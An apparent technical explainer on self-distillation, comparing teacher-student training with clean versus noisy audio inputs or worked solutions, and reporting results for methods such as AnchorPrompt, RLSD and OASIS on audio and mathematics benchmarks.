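### Why the student never says it could not hear

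A sensible employee would ask, "Sorry, was that fifteen or fifty?" Neither divergence teaches the student to ask this, because the number is clear in the teacher's input. Suppose the teacher gives such a reply a probability of 0.0001 on every clean call. Forward KL leaves the student at 0.0001, while reverse KL raises it to about 0.0003 through division by $Z$. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) notes that this division can increase a probability, in a study of students with two reference models. In both cases the student's uncertainty shows only in its token probabilities, so the customer reads "fifteen" with no sign of doubt.

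Training on teacher-generated text makes this worse in longer replies. When the teacher generated "fifteen", the customer had said "fifteen" more than 99% of the time, so the student learns to continue as if the number were certain. On-policy training is a little better because the student's own "fifteen" is right only 70% of the time, and the teacher may begin a correction when its clean input contains "fifty". But the student's noisy input doesn't show which replies need correcting, so the student can learn only how often to correct itself.

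*PAST* (2026) proves that a student can learn nothing from a perfect teacher. In its example, the task is to write a string of zeros and ones in which every digit is the same. The student picks each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher can see the final digit of the student's attempt and repeats it at every position, which always succeeds. Because the student cannot see that digit in advance, it can only learn the average of the teacher's outputs over both possibilities. That average is an even split between zero and one, which is what the student was already doing.

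### A refusal as the target

AnchorPrompt adds the missing reply to the training data by making "CANNOT DETERMINE" the target for extreme noise. Mousavi and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a soft prompt, eight vectors that occupy eight token positions between the recording and the question. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the soft prompt contains 28,672 numbers, and training took 3.3 hours on one graphics card. The teacher, which has no soft prompt, answers each clean question once. The student is then trained with ordinary cross-entropy to reproduce the assigned target on clean and altered versions of 1,200 questions, so the method resembles BCT with far fewer trainable numbers. The alterations also include false captions, such as "Context: this recording is believed to contain crow."

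The next table gives accuracy in percent before and after training, as a simple average over the SAKURA, MMAU and MMAR benchmarks. The noise column covers 10 and 0 decibels, and the masking column covers recordings with 40% or 60% of the sound silenced.

| Model | Clean | Noise | Masking | False caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.5 → 70.2 | 57.6 → 64.1 | 54.8 → 62.3 | 25.1 → 64.7 |
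| Qwen3-Omni | 69.9 → 75.2 | 62.1 → 73.0 | 57.3 → 68.7 | 35.5 → 74.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 67.2 → 66.9 | 62.9 → 63.2 | 61.1 → 62.3 | 17.0 → 63.0 |

The method works best against false captions, where the recording still contains the answer and the model only has to ignore the caption. Training hardly changed Audio Flamingo 3's performance under noise and masking. Part of the Qwen models' improvement comes from answering questions they used to refuse. Before training, each refused about a tenth of the clean questions. This is odd because a student that copied its teacher exactly would still refuse them.

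The useful figures for the extreme conditions are how often the model still picks an option and how often it refuses a clean question, again as percentages averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Model | Answers given silence | Answers at −20 decibels | Refusals on clean recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.1 → 0.2 | 37.1 → 7.4 | 11.2 → 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 27.5 → 0.0 | 16.2 → 5.7 | 10.2 → 0.0 |
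| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100 → 4.1 | 100 → 9.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Before training, Audio Flamingo 3 chose an option for every silent recording. Afterwards it almost always declined to answer them, without declining clean recordings more often. The hand-written instruction to admit missing evidence did not produce this result in any of the three models. However, the training data included both extreme conditions, silence and very loud hiss, so a model could score this well by recognising those two conditions. Mousavi and colleagues say that the figures measure how well the model learned its refusal targets, not whether it can detect missing evidence in general.

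The tests also included two changes absent from training. When the answer options changed order, agreement with the clean answer rose in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the recording had a strong echo, agreement rose in seven of nine, but the accuracy lost to the echo shrank in some combinations and grew in others.

### Where to put the threshold

AnchorPrompt's rule chooses these targets by noise level alone, but whether the noise hides the necessary evidence also depends on the question. Noise at 0 decibels might hide the end of "fifteen" but leave it clear that the caller is a man speaking English. The clean answer would then be the right target for a question about the language but the wrong one for a question about the number, and the rule assigns it to both. At −20 decibels the rule assigns a refusal to both, although a listener might still make out that someone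 is speaking.

The clean-answer targets extended to −10 decibels and 80% silence, but the published accuracy figures stop at 0 decibels and 60% silence, so they don't cover the levels next to the cut-off. Luo and colleagues' tests suggest that −10 decibels may already be too noisy for such targets, since the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni did barely better with the noisy recording than with silence. Those tests used other kinds of noise, so the comparison is rough.

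A developer could set the target for each question separately by checking whether the model does better with the noisy recording than with silence. This check needs a set of similar questions with known answers, because a single right answer may be luck. The developer must also decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers, which no measurement can settle. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Answering "fifteen" then earns $0.7-0.3c$ on average, which beats refusing only if $c$ is below 2.33. Guessing may therefore be reasonable in a quiz, where mistakes do little harm, but not when the number is a dose in milligrams.

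### Teachers that have seen the solution

More evidence about hidden information comes from self-distillation for reasoning, where the teacher reads a worked solution and the student reads only the problem. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* measured how the solution changes the teacher's writing. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong, and counted how often it used ten words that signal doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

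| What the model saw besides the problem | Share correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response written with the full solution in view | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Fine-tuning the model on 800 correct responses written without help left its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, nearly unchanged, at 51.0% compared with 54.8% before. Fine-tuning it instead on 800 correct responses written with the full solution in view cut its accuracy to 20.2%. The model had learned to write as if it already knew the solution.

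On-policy training had the same effect. The student's and teacher's predictions differed most at words expressing doubt, with a divergence at "Hmm" of up to 6.8 times the average. Training therefore discouraged these expressions of doubt most strongly. The paper reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 41% for this model, 12% for Qwen3-8B and 46% for Qwen3-1.7B. Showing the teacher only the final write-up reduced the damage.

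Shorter responses alone could have caused the losses, so the researchers also penalised the ten words directly during GRPO, without a teacher. Accuracy fell again, though by less. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others, because a model penalised for writing "wait" or "check" probably checks less as well as expressing less doubt. Asking the teacher to include its uncertainty raised the count from 8.8 to only 31.4 words, and training with such a teacher still reduced accuracy.

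The harm depended on how varied the problems were. With 128 or fewer training questions, self-distillation raised training scores quickly and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind GRPO. On competition problems outside the training set, it did worst when the training set was smallest. Earlier successes with the method came partly from chemistry questions of only six types, where a model can learn the routine and has little need to express uncertainty.

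### Why accuracy peaks early

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found a related failure in a vision-language model. Accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 updates and then declined, while the model increasingly referred to a solution that was not in its prompt, using phrases such as "the reference solution says". The divergence between student and teacher dropped briefly and then stayed flat.

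Their explanation starts from the forward-KL loss that no student can remove. In the phone example, a student that has reached a probability of 0.696 for "fifteen" still gets an update from every call. Its logit for "fifteen" rises by 0.294 times the step size when the customer said "fifteen" and falls by 0.686 times the step size when the customer said "fifty". Weighted by 70% and 30%, these changes cancel. But each training step uses only one batch, and once the useful part of the update has shrunk to nothing, only these opposing changes remain. The student can fit them by memorising which problem goes with which solution, or which caller's voice goes with which number.

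Memorisation can happen this way, but it doesn't have to. Ordinary training on inconsistent labels produces the same kind of leftover updates, and a low learning rate often keeps them harmless. In these experiments, self-distillation used ten times the learning rate of the methods that did better, which could explain some of the early peak.

The remedy in *Self-Distilled RLVR* is RLSD, which lets an answer key decide whether a response becomes more or less likely and uses the teacher only to divide the credit among its tokens. If $A$ is the response's advantage, token $t$ receives

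$$\hat A_t=A\left[(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\Big)^{\operatorname{sign}(A)},\,0.8,\,1.2\right)\right],$$

where $P_T$ and $P_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token. In a wrong response, the exponent inverts the ratio, so tokens that the teacher disfavours get more of the blame.

Across five benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 51.5%, self-distillation 52.5%, GRPO 53.9% and RLSD 56.2%. RLSD's gain over GRPO is surprisingly large for such a small change. The weight $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and reached zero after 50 of the 200 updates, so the teacher altered each token's credit by at most 10% during those 50 updates and did not alter it afterward. Yang and colleagues describe their experiments as limited, and the main results cover a single model.

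RLSD would not teach the student to ask the customer to repeat the number either. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the student does best by always saying "fifteen". It learns to ask only if asking earns more than 0.7, the average reward for that guess.

Hossain and colleagues keep the teacher's distribution as the target but restrict where they apply it. They cut off a small model's attempts partway and let the student or the teacher finish them. When the original attempt had failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. When it had succeeded, the teacher did so 99% of the time and the student 95%, so the teacher relied on little information that the student lacked. Their method, OASIS, samples eight attempts per problem and trains only on the shortest correct one. On competition mathematics, it gained 3.2 to 3.8 points across three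 model sizes, while the gain from ordinary self-distillation shrank from 3.05 points on the smallest model to 0.14 on the largest. Some of the benefit may come from training on finished solutions, since most of the failed attempts ran out of space before finishing.

The same filter would work less well on short answers, where lucky guesses are much more common than in long calculations. If noise hides the number and the student guesses "fifty" 30% of the time, at least one of its eight attempts will be correct on 94% of the calls where the customer said "fifty".

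### How far the comparison with clean inputs holds

*One Symptom, Three Levers* gives a criterion that covers both settings. Giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its own input, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorise it. Irrelevant cues and legible typing errors are safe by this criterion. For example, the prompt "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2+2?" contains the whole clean question, so the teacher has no information that the student lacks, and the loss can in principle reach zero. The comparison with worked solutions therefore applies to noise that destroys information, and more strongly the more information is lost.

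Even when noise hides what the answer depends on, a clean recording gives the teacher less information than a solution would. A teacher that hears "fifteen boxes at eight dollars each" still has to work out the total, and it can still write "let me check that". But it no longer doubts what the customer said, so training on its responses should mainly suppress expressions of that doubt and leave the habit of checking arithmetic intact.

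The available comparisons fit this view loosely. *Self-Distilled RLVR* added a teacher given the solution to GRPO, and the average fell from 53.9% to 52.9%. Luo and colleagues added a teacher given clean audio to GRPO, and accuracy rose from 59.9% to 61.5%. The tasks and models differ, and each figure seems to come from one run. Responses became much shorter under NOPD, which is one of the warning signs, but accuracy rose. None of the clean-to-noisy experiments counted expressions of doubt before and after training, which would be a simple test.

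### Noise for one question, evidence for another

In EchoDistill's airplane example, the added sound of water has no bearing on which vehicle is making the noise, so the answer from the clean recording is the right target. If the question were whether the airplane is flying near the sea, the water would be the best evidence in the recording. A teacher given only the clean recording would answer from the engine sound alone, and training would teach the student to disregard the water even though it had correctly detected it.

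AnchorPrompt's captions raise the same difficulty in text. A caption on a recording is often true, and a listener who can barely make out a bird call would be right to use it. Every caption in the experiment named a wrong option, so the model could not learn when to trust a caption. It may even have learned to rule out whichever option the caption names, which would make it do badly when captions are true. Qwen3-Omni scored 80.2% on SAKURA with a false caption and 79.3% on the clean questions. Such a habit would produce this pattern, but a difference this small could also be chance.

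A developer therefore has to classify the added material separately for each question. In the same pair of recordings, the clean one can supply the target for the question about the airplane, but the target for the question about the sea has to come from the one that includes the sound of water.
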